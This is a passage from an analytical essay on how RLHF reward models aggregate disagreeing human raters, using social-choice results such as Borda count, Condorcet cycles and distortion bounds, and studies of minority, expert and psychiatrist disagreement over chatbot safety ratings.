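If only one person rates each comparison, as in most of the InstructGPT data, that person's label is automatically the majority label. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities under this condition. But if each of the three colour comparisons goes to one of the five raters at random, blue wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and red wins both of its 40% of the time. In the other 24% of cases, each colour wins once, so there is no winner.

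That last outcome is a Condorcet cycle, in which red beats green, green beats blue and blue beats red. No set of scores can reproduce it, because red would have to score higher than itself. Cycles can also arise when everyone votes on everything and each person's ranking is consistent. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no cycle. They also proved that, with at least three raters, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The second result assumes that raters' rankings are drawn at random and that every possible ranking has some chance of occurring. Real raters agree that some answers are bad, so cycles may be much rarer among the responses that a developer compares.

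In a simple three-way cycle, the Borda count and Copeland's rule both produce a tie. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that chance events in training would then probably give one response a slightly higher score, although it is no better than the others.

### Mean ratings

Some developers ask raters to score each response separately and train the critic to predict the average. This third rule can hide disagreement completely. Suppose four raters give one response 1, 1, 5 and 5, and give another 3, 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3, so a critic that predicts the average perfectly will give them the same score, even though the raters disagreed only about the first.

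Unlike votes, mean ratings reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of its users come from richer families and lose one point of satisfaction from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain ten points. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or +1.2 points, so mentioning the grant gets the higher mean rating. But in pairwise comparisons, the answer without the grant wins by four to one.

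That example makes mean ratings look better, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In practice, a rater who uses only 1s and 5s also moves the average more than one who rarely strays from the middle of the scale, even if both feel equally strongly.

Ratings can also be combined without averaging them. Halpern and colleagues discuss Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. For the four raters above, the divisive response scores 1 × 1 × 5 × 5 = 25 and the lukewarm one scores 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. A developer who wanted to avoid alienating anyone might prefer this ranking, but could not get it from the averages alone.

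### Majorities and compromises

A common objection to RLHF, that a single critic always sides with the majority, is only sometimes true. The critic does side with the majority when there are only two responses, as with the Pell Grant, or when it is trained on majority labels and one response beats all the others. With pooled labels and more than two responses, it can go against the majority, as when red outscores blue although most raters prefer blue.

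Red does well because no rater ranks it last, while blue is first for three raters and last for two. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count tends to favour responses that many people find acceptable and to mark down those that attract both strong support and strong opposition. Whether that is desirable depends on the prompt. A compromise may be the best answer to a question about wedding etiquette, but the same tendency can favour bland writing over writing with character.

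Siththaranjan and colleagues show the effect in a synthetic experiment. They numbered a set of options from 0 to 1. Everyone valued each option below 0.8 at its number. For options from 0.8 upwards, half the population valued each one at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so its average value was still its number. Option 0.9 is therefore worth more on average than option 0.79, but it wins only half of its comparisons, while option 0.79 wins about 89%. The scores from ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average values.

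This tendency does not reliably protect minorities, and it also depends on which other responses are compared. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two and gets the higher score.

### Irrelevant alternatives and near-duplicates

Green affects the outcome even though every rater prefers red to it. Adding green changes nobody's opinion of red or blue, but it gives red five more wins and blue only three. The Borda count therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

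Near-duplicates can have the same effect. Suppose the data also contains paraphrases of blue that raters can't tell apart, so votes between the versions split evenly. Each extra version adds two wins for red and two and a half for every version of blue. With four versions of blue, each has 13.5 wins to red's 13, so blue takes the lead.

This matters for language models because a model usually writes the responses that raters compare. If it phrases one answer in ten ways and another in two, the number of variants partly reflects how the model tends to write and has little to do with what people want. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard fit is not robust to such approximate clones. Their remedy gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. In a case study that used one prompt and language models in place of human raters, adding clones changed the standard scores much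 more than the weighted ones.

The remedy requires a measure of how similar two responses are. A developer must decide, for example, whether the same advice in a kinder tone is a duplicate or a different answer. Treating the two as duplicates could hide a difference that raters care about.

### How a unanimous vote can lose

If every rater prefers red to green, every rater gives red more Borda points, so red must score higher, provided the model can give each response any score. But real reward models compute all their scores with the same parameters, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can score a response below one that every rater considers worse.

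They studied linear reward models, in which the score is a weighted sum of a response's features. A version of their counterexample needs only two features, such as detail and warmth. Three of the five raters value both features equally. The other two dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Response a has two units of detail and one of warmth, b has one of each, and c has neither. The first three raters rank them a, b, c, and the other two rank them c, b, a.

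The raters split three to two on every pair, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the scores rise in equal steps from c to b to a. The weights that achieve this are about 0.27 for detail and exactly 0 for warmth.

We now add a near-copy of each response. The copy of c has very slightly less detail than c, and its gain in warmth is twice its loss of detail. All five raters prefer the copy to c, the first three because the extra warmth outweighs the lost detail and the other two because they prefer less detail. But if the copies are close enough to the originals, the best weights hardly change, so warmth still gets almost no weight. The copy therefore scores lower than c because it has less detail.

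*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the problem to a limited budget. When raters disagree about a pair, a large gap in either direction incurs a penalty, which keeps the weights small. Comparisons that are common, or that involve large differences between responses, then have the most influence on the weights. The unanimous comparison above has very little influence because the difference between its responses is tiny.

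Majority labels only partly solve this. Ge and colleagues show that these labels restore the majority's ranking whenever one exists and a linear model can express it, but prove that no linear rule based only on who wins each majority vote always respects unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy extend this failure to more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. They rule it out for linear models under idealised conditions, where comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in the feature space and the differences between responses are equally large.

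These proofs show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and large reward models learn their own features instead of using a fixed set. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives some practical evidence. Its algorithm violates unanimity and majority rankings less often than the linear Bradley-Terry fit on both synthetic and real preference data. Perfect agreement among many raters is rare. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, which can easily all favour the same response.

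### Distortion

Even if a developer only wants to maximize users' average satisfaction, votes may not contain enough information to identify the best response. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the potential loss with a ratio called distortion. It is the average utility of the best response divided by that of the response a method selects, calculated for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means that the method always matches the best response's average utility, and a distortion of 3 means that users could get as little as a third of it.

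Their analysis assumes that each user's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1. Users choose between two responses at random, with a probability that depends on their own utilities:

P(user prefers x to y) = σ(η(u(x) − u(y)))

A larger η makes users more likely to choose the response they value more. (The paper writes β for η, but it is not the KL coefficient.) With unlimited comparisons and no KL penalty, the distortion of the Borda count, and therefore of RLHF, is at most

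[(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))]²

For large η, it is also at least about η. If each user supplies only one comparison and there are many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below the quantity in square brackets, which is roughly η/2 for large η.

At η = 1, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 73% of the time, and the upper bound for the Borda count is 1.17. At η = 5, the user makes that choice 99% of the time and the bound is 6.4, while the limit for any rule is 2.5. More reliable choices allow a greater loss because a user who chooses reliably votes almost the same way over a moderate difference as over a huge one, so the votes give less information about the size of the difference.

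Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit applies to all rules by considering a population in which a small minority values one response highly. Suppose that η = 5 and that a fifth of users value that response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining four-fifths value it at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every comparison is almost exactly even, because the minority nearly always votes for its favourite and the majority votes against it only about 62% of the time. The results therefore don't distinguish the special response from the rest, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

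RLHF's distortion is worse if the policy must stay close to its starting model. It can then grow exponentially with η, partly because the responses that raters compared may differ from those the policy can easily produce. For some ways of choosing the pairs to compare, the distortion has no upper limit.

These are worst cases, and results on an ordinary set of prompts may be much less extreme. They also require one person's 0.8 to mean the same as another's, an assumption many economists would dispute. But the missing information is not always hard to get. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which collecting two comparisons from each rater, instead of one, makes it possible to work out what kinds of rater there are and how common each is.

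### Every rule has a cost

The alternatives to the Borda count also have faults, so none of this shows that developers should abandon it. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any method of turning every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking must violate unanimity, depend on irrelevant alternatives, or make one person a dictator. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this theorem to RLHF, along with Amartya Sen's related proof that a rule that respects unanimity cannot always give individuals the final say over their own private matters.

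Copeland's rule ignores the size of a victory, so blue's three-to-two win over red counts as much as red's five-to-nothing win over green. Mean ratings depend on how people use the scale. The Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, can reward insincere voting. If the three raters who prefer blue pretend to like green more than red, red's total falls from seven to four, green's rises to five, and blue wins with six. An individual contractor who sees one pair at a time could hardly plan this, but a coordinated group might.

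The choice of rule doesn't always matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda order matches the order of average utilities if disagreement amounts to random variation that is independent and has the same distribution for every response. So when raters are only a little erratic, a developer will probably get a sensible ranking without considering the voting rule. The two orders can differ when people disagree more about some responses than others, as they do in contested cases.

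The second premise is therefore strongest as a complaint that developers choose a rule without examining it. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that many machine-learning systems already combine people's preferences in this way without explicit scrutiny of the values involved. A developer could defend any of the three rules. Majority labels suit questions with a correct answer and reasonably reliable raters, for the reasons Condorcet gave. Pooled labels suit an assistant that should give answers most people find acceptable, and mean ratings suit cases where a few people have much more at stake than everyone else. But the defence has to match the task, so a developer can't justify pooling labels just because it is the default setting.

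### What the theorems leave out

The Borda theorem applies to one prompt with several responses and unlimited votes on every pair. A typical preference dataset has thousands of prompts, often with only two responses each, and at most a handful of raters per pair. A prompt with two responses can't have a compromise candidate, so if a trained critic favours compromises, it must have learned this from patterns across prompts. It might learn from thousands of separate comparisons that blunt answers divide raters and cautious ones seldom offend, and then score a new cautious answer highly.

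The result also depends on which comparisons are in the data. If nobody compares red with green, red loses its five wins over green, and the best fit to the pooled labels puts blue 0.41 points above both, although no rater's opinion has changed. Filtering the ratings also affects the result. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, a method that is neither the Borda count nor Copeland's rule.

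An election is only a partial model of reward learning. Every candidate in an election is on the ballot, but a critic has to score unrated responses to new prompts, on behalf of people who gave no ratings. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) discusses how the differences between the two settings affect well-known results about voting.

A reward model also determines which responses count as different, because it converts each response into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and computes the score from that. If two responses have the same embedding, they must get the same score, even if raters strongly prefer one. Dong and colleagues show that a more detailed embedding reduces this error but can expose more cycles, which no single score can fit. In their tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of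 detail. A larger or more sensitive critic may therefore distinguish responses better but still be unable to reconcile raters' preferences.

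## Dissenting raters: minorities and experts

The third premise of the argument against the single score is that some of the views the score loses have a claim to be counted. Its defenders usually talk about minority views, but "the minority" can mean four different kinds of people.

A dissenting rater can be anyone who is outnumbered on one item, like the two who preferred the list of methods for the pet prompt. Almost every rater is sometimes outnumbered in this way. A dissenter can also be a member of a social minority, such as a Muslim rater who judges posts about headscarves and may side with the majority on everything else. Laypeople can outvote an expert, for instance if one mathematician among five raters notices that the Sieve of Eratosthenes doesn't find generators. Experts can also disagree with each other, in which case their qualifications don't settle who is right.

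### Information, stakes and equal votes

A rater's dissent may matter because the rater knows something the others don't, is the person who gets hurt if the others are wrong, or has the same right to a say as everyone else. One of these reasons can apply without the others, and they call for different remedies.

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) studies coded expressions, which have an ordinary meaning for most readers and a second, often hateful meaning for a few. Its example is a call to end "the cosmopolitan experiment", in which "cosmopolitan" probably means worldly to many people and secretly means Jewish to some. Suppose four of five raters see a post with this phrase as a complaint about globalisation, while the fifth, who is Jewish and knows the usage, labels it hateful. The majority label would then be "harmless", despite the fifth rater's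 knowledge of the coded meaning.

But the same word can be coded in one post and innocent in another, as *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) stresses. Suppose the next post praises a cosmopolitan neighbourhood for its restaurants, and one rater, who has learned to watch for the word "cosmopolitan", flags it as hateful. The vote is again four to one, but this time the lone rater is wrong, despite being sincere and attentive.

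The votes alone don't distinguish the two cases, and Dawid and Skene's procedure would raise its estimate of both raters' error rates. A developer needs the raters' reasons to tell the cases apart. For *Antisemitic Messages?* (2023), two people labelled each tweet under a published definition of antisemitism. Anyone who called a tweet antisemitic had to select the section of the definition that applied, and could tick a box if they personally disagreed with the definition. The two people then discussed the tweets they had labelled differently. In such a discussion, the rater who recognised the insult could explain where the phrase comes from, and the other four would probably change their labels. The rater who misread the restaurant post would probably withdraw the flag. Both disagreements would then disappear, so if a dissenter's claim rests on better information, the developer should investigate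 the split and has little reason to preserve it.

Now suppose that all five raters accept that the insult is coded, but three still think it too mild to remove. Missing information no longer explains their disagreement. The Jewish rater can still object that she has to live with such posts and the other raters don't. That is a reason to give her view extra weight, though it doesn't show how much. Removing the post also affects the person who wrote it.

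An equal right to be heard entitles her only to one vote in five, which she already had. Whether that is enough depends on what fairness requires, and Munir and colleagues distinguish two answers, *niti* and *nyaya*. *Niti* is fair procedure, with standard rules applied consistently, and a majority vote does well by that test. *Nyaya* is the removal of manifest injustice, so it matters whether the same people keep losing. If a group makes up a tenth of the rater pool and the developer assigns raters at random, 59% of five-person panels will have no member of the group, and fewer than 1% will have a majority from it. A small group with a distinctive view of posts about itself will therefore lose almost every vote on them, whereas the two people who lost the vote on the pet prompt may win the next one.

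### Predicting what the targeted group would say

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that if a statement may demean a group, the group's members are the people most affected and probably have the most relevant experience. They don't extend this argument to every dissenter, since only some dissenters are better informed or have more at stake.

Their system is meant to find statements on which the targeted group would disagree with the majority. One language model predicts which group a text targets. Another predicts how offensive a particular person would find the text, from 0 to 4, using a short description of their background and their answers to a survey about life online. The system combines the two to predict how raters in the targeted group would rate the text.

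Compared with a model that saw only the text, this reduced the average error in predicting an individual's rating from 0.88 points to 0.69. For the targeted group's mean rating, the error fell from 0.76 to 0.59. But the system was less accurate on the texts where it was most needed, those that members of the targeted group found at least somewhat offensive. Its error on these was 0.80, compared with 0.73 for individual members' ratings overall. It also named exactly the right groups for only 58 of the 100 texts that Fleisig and colleagues checked by hand. Average errors also don't show how many disagreements with the majority the system would catch.

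The most useful single fact about a rater was their opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem, followed closely by their race. So the system partly learned about attitudes, which vary a great deal within any group.

Later studies disagreed about how much demographic information helps. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) concludes that language models can't be expected to predict a person's ratings from demographic information without examples of how that person rates. In the 2023 system, however, adding an identifier for each rater had made predictions slightly worse. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) finds that combinations of attributes contribute substantially, whereas earlier work that used one attribute at a time had found no contribution.

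Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain much of the conflict. In their three datasets, no single attribute accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Demographic information gave little consistent help in predicting individuals' ratings, but it helped more clearly in estimating the average view of a group or of the whole population. Individual quirks outweigh the group difference in any one rating, but they cancel out when many ratings are averaged.

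Even a small difference between groups can determine how a post is labeled. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another group of equal size find a post offensive. The majorities are opposed, so the label would depend on which group a developer asked. Yet group membership explains just 1% of the variation in ratings, and two people from the same group agree 50.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% for people from different groups. Low explained variation therefore doesn't mean that the groups agree, but it does mean that one member represents a group poorly. A single panelist from the 55% group, for example, has a 45% chance of voting against that group's majority.

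### The DICES ratings

One of the three datasets in that study was DICES, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) built to study disagreement about the safety of chatbots. Most rating tasks use three to five raters per item, too few to compare groups. For the more balanced half, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The researchers recruited similar numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white raters in three age groups. Each rater answered 16 questions about each conversation, on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as that rater judging it unsafe.

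Aroyo and colleagues reported that raters disagreed a great deal and that some demographic attributes mattered more than others. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a related study of safety ratings, found that race and gender had little effect separately but stronger effects in combination. Women reported fewer safety risks than men among Asian raters, but more among white and South Asian raters. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a similar dataset for generated images and also found differences between groups.

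DICES became a standard citation for the idea that raters' backgrounds predict their views of safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that no single attribute explains more than 1.7% of the variation in its ratings. Combinations of attributes may explain more, and a small percentage can still matter for a group's average, as the arithmetic above shows. But these data don't justify treating any one rater as representative of a group.

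DICES also shows how hard it is to remove bad ratings without removing unusual ones. The researchers dropped 19 of the 123 raters, including some who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. They acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from error, badly designed tasks and poor items.

### Members of a group disagree too

Outsiders sometimes miss harm that insiders see, as in the story of the coded insult. In *STAR* (2024), raters judged whether chatbots had broken rules against hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes. Raters from the group concerned found a violation in 45% of cases, and outsiders in 30%. But *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) finds only a mild tendency for people to be more sensitive to hate against their own group, and the tendency does not hold for every group.

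Outsiders sometimes object more than members of the group a post is about. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups. For each post, three members of the group and three outsiders judged whether it would be toxic to the group. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often missed harm in posts about Asian people, but in posts about women, Black people, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, they more often saw harm that the group's members did not. A developer who tried to correct for missed insults by giving extra weight to the most offended raters would make the latter cases worse.

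Chance would account for some of the 27.5%. Even if all raters shared one view and each departed from it at random one time in five, the majorities of two three-person panels would disagree on about 19% of posts. Chance wouldn't account for the differences in direction between groups, so those differences are better evidence than the 27.5% that group membership matters. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that ratings from the targeted group should be the gold standard.

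A year later, Christina Chance, the second author of that paper, led a study that makes the conclusion harder to accept. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters about posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Raters within each community barely agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. Interviews suggested that personal history was part of the reason. The study can't show what any community thinks, because it had only 21 raters, recruited through networks for AI researchers, and the posts often gave no clue to who was speaking. But raters with similar jobs and a shared identity still disagreed, so asking the right group doesn't remove the need to decide how to handle disagreement.

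Researchers can rarely check whether insiders are better informed, because usually nobody has the correct answer. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) could check, because it compared readers' labels with what the people who wrote the posts said they had felt. For the typical post, the majority label from readers in the writer's own group included all the emotions the writer reported, while the majority label from outsiders included half. Insiders weren't more precise, though, since a similar share of the emotions they named were ones the writer hadn't reported. This supports consulting insiders to avoid missing things, but not assuming that they are right whenever they see something.

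### Experts outvoted by laypeople

All 350 of the DICES conversations described above also have a label from a trust and safety expert, which five other experts checked. The expert label differed from the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all the conversations, the expert label was unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% it was the reverse.

Whether the experts' ratings should override the majority's depends on what the experts know. A mathematician who spots a false claim about a sieve knows something the other raters would accept once they heard it. The DICES experts wrote rating guidelines and oversaw safety evaluations for the company, so they knew better than anyone which conversations broke its rules. If the task was to apply those rules, the lay majority was wrong about all of the roughly 119 conversations on which the two groups disagreed. But the experts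 count only as six more, unusually cautious, members of the public if the task was to find out what the public considers unsafe.

Replacing lay raters with an LLM judge may not bring ratings closer to experts' views. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), a judge agreed with lay users 80% of the time about answers on diet and mental health, more often than it agreed with specialists.

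### Three psychiatrists

Appealing to expertise can't settle a disagreement among experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines such disagreements in detail for chatbot responses about mental health.

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. The messages covered ten risks, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts, going along with delusions and punishing behaviour caused by ADHD. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, answered every message, producing 360 responses. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales and discussing practice ratings. They then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each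 psychiatrist for up to an hour.

The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses. A value of 1 would mean the psychiatrists gave identical scores. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or higher are excellent.

| Factor | Reliability of one psychiatrist | Reliability of the three averaged |
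|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Every figure for a single psychiatrist is poor. Averaging the raters' scores improves the figures because individual quirks partly cancel out, but no factor reaches 0.60, the threshold for "good."

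Disagreement was greatest on responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where scores differed from the psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points. It was smallest on ADHD, at 0.46. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The finding is still a concern because suicide and psychosis are the topics on which a developer would most want firm guidance.

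The boundaries factor concerned how clearly a response conveyed the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a score of 2, while Expert A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. C explained in the interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional, and was surprised that so few responses contained one. A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Without C's explanation, the scores would look careless, and they would have come close to failing the DICES test for raters who give everything the same label.

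Jafari and colleagues used interviews to trace such differences to three clinical outlooks. Expert A first checked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed it if not. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold response would make people close the chat. Expert C emphasised culture and circumstances, and wanted the chatbot to be explicit about its limits because it can't determine how isolated its user is or who they could turn to. The researchers regard all three as legitimate approaches that coexist in psychiatry.

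### An average that nobody holds

Suppose the developer averages A's and C's scores. The numbers below are invented but match the standards that A and C described.

| Response | Expert A | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests professional help and reminds the user that it is an AI | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Suggests professional help | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Does neither | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average ratings give one point for suggesting help and another for adding the reminder, but neither psychiatrist agrees with that scoring. A thinks the reminder adds nothing if the response already suggests help, and C thinks suggesting help without the reminder deserves no points. A critic trained on the averages would learn a third standard that no clinician had proposed or defended.

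The average can still be useful here because it gives the top rank to a response that both psychiatrists accept, and people often settle for compromises that were nobody's first choice. Averaging is a bigger problem when satisfying one expert means failing another. If B thought the reminder made a response cold enough to drive the user away, no response would satisfy everyone, and the average would depend on how many psychiatrists with each view the developer had hired.

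More raters wouldn't solve this. If additional psychiatrists disagreed about as much as these three, the developer would need 32 of them to raise the reliability of the average score for boundaries to 0.75. The average would then be stable, but it would still mix incompatible standards.

A written rule could settle the matter. *VERA-MH* (2026) presents a rubric for judging how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, and one of its five questions is whether the chatbot reminds users of AI's limitations. Raters who follow the rubric must give C's standard some weight, whatever their own views. This is the prescriptive labelling that Röttger and colleagues describe, and it shifts the dispute from the raters to the people who write the rubric. A rubric doesn't guarantee agreement, though. In an early trial reported in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians with limited training gave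 matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question.

### How far the psychiatrists' result reaches

Jafari and colleagues rightly describe their study as an existence proof. It shows that experts can disagree this much, but a sample of three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, isn't enough to establish how often they do.

Other panels suggest that low agreement about mental health is not a chance result. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had 27 clinicians rate how concerning chatbot replies were, and the reliability of a single clinician was 0.31. They didn't examine the clinicians' outlooks, so their result replicates the disagreement but doesn't confirm the explanation. Experts in other fields agree more. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional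 Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts graded diagnoses and prescriptions, and the reliability of their averaged scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. The comparable range for the psychiatrists is 0.22 to 0.56, and their smaller panel explains only part of the gap. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) resolved most labels by combining several physicians' ratings.

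It is also unclear how deeply the psychiatrists disagreed. A second statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.203 for boundaries, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one rater scoring high where the others scored low. A difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, although neither had ranked any response above another. Most reward models learn from comparisons, and a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree about which of two responses is better. The psychiatrists never made direct comparisons.

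Differences in strictness don't fully explain the experts' disagreement. Expert B's scores for empathy and boundaries were strongly correlated (0.90), while A's were much less so (0.40), which suggests that they understood the factors differently. The paper also cites C's very high scores on the two harm factors as a sign that C consistently saw more danger, but this evidence is less reliable because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor. If that description is right, C's scores mean that C saw the least danger.

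Each psychiatrist scored each response once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. They complained that they had to imagine the person receiving the response, and B pointed out that two raters might imagine different people. So some of their disagreement came from missing facts about that person. The researchers didn't try further discussion, because they doubt it would have resolved the disagreement and worry it would have produced conformity.

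*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that missing facts do matter. It analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians about AI answers to health questions. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation, so few physicians were consistently strict or lenient in the way C was. But these physicians applied specific written criteria, and the 2.4% wouldn't capture an outlook that affects only certain cases. About 82% of the variation remained unexplained, and with a median of two physicians per case, principled differences can't be distinguished from slips.

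Finally, qualified experts can still be wrong. Expert A observed that psychiatrists predict suicide risk with only 54% accuracy, and Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement did only marginally better than chance. So psychiatrists may not be much better informed on the questions where the three disagreed most. Even if they had agreed, they could have been wrong, and *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) gives the same warning about panels of LLM judges. Patients have less training but more at stake, and the three outlooks affect them differently. Strict boundaries, for example, may protect someone who relies too heavily on a chatbot but alienate someone who has no other support. The psychiatrists can describe that choice, but their training doesn't entitle them to make it for everyone.

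### Diversity for its own sake

The arguments so far try to show that a particular dissenter deserves to be heard. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) make a broader argument in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. Researchers first treated variation between raters as noise and later as a signal that could improve their models. Xu and colleagues want them to treat it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it embodies the plurality of human values. On this view, developers should preserve the variation even if doing so improves no measure of performance.

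This position is attractive because, unlike the other arguments, it doesn't require dissenters to prove superior knowledge or greater suffering before anyone records their view. But it applies only to what Xu and colleagues call legitimate disagreement, which excludes errors such as misread instructions. They concede that separating the two is difficult in practice. The rater who misread the restaurant post adds variety to the data, but nobody benefits if a critic learns from that rating. The same is true when physicians disagree because a conversation left out the patient's age. Before a developer can value a disagreement for its own sake, somebody has to find out what kind it is, which again requires raters' reasons and repeat ratings.

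One could also value diversity but deny that its value lies in the labels. Most people prize others' freedom to think for themselves, and a developer doesn't take that freedom away by choosing one standard for one product. The choice is more troubling when a few companies' products answer questions for a large part of the population.

Xu and colleagues accept that some decisions need a single outcome, and offer courts as a model. Judges who can't agree decide by majority, and the court publishes the dissenting opinions alongside the binding ruling, where later courts can use them. A dissenter might ask for their view to be recorded or for it to override the majority. Recording a view takes little effort and requires only that the view be sincere and not a plain mistake, so the third premise is easy to defend if it means only that dissent should be recorded. Letting a view override the majority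 requires a further reason, such as the dissenter having knowledge the others would accept or bearing most of the harm. The Jewish rater in the first example has both. Judging by one study, Expert C has a reasoned position that two colleagues don't share.

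## Contested cases that the critic scores as settled

The fourth premise of the argument against the single score is that the critic does not mark the cases where it has dropped somebody's view, so a contested case can look settled. With pooled labels, a split vote should leave a narrower gap between two scores than a unanimous vote, as in the pet prompt example. A developer might therefore treat a narrow gap as a warning, but the warning is useful only if narrow gaps occur mainly where raters disagree.

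### Three reasons for a narrow gap

A critic can give both responses to the pet prompt the same score for different reasons. The raters may find the responses equally good and pick at random if forced to choose. Half the raters may firmly prefer A and the other half B. Or all the raters may agree, but the critic's training data doesn't show which response they favour. In each case, the best available prediction is a 50% chance that the next rater will choose A, which means a score gap of zero.

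Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gives a formula that separates them. Applied to the pet prompt, with a vote for A counted as +1 and a vote for B as −1, it splits the variance of the next vote into three parts:

Var(vote) = σ² + E[τ²] + Var(m)

Here σ² measures how much one person's votes would vary if that person judged the same pair repeatedly, and τ² measures how much raters differ from one another (E[τ²] is the critic's best estimate of τ²). The last term is the critic's uncertainty about m, the average view of all the raters the critic represents.

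| Situation | Variation within raters | Variation between raters | Uncertainty about the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raters are evenly divided | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The critic lacks information | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 1, so a critic that reports only its total uncertainty gives the same reading for all of them, even though they need different remedies. If the critic lacks information, a handful of votes will show which response everyone prefers, but if raters are divided, more votes will only confirm the division. It takes repeat votes from the same people to tell whether raters are divided or indifferent.

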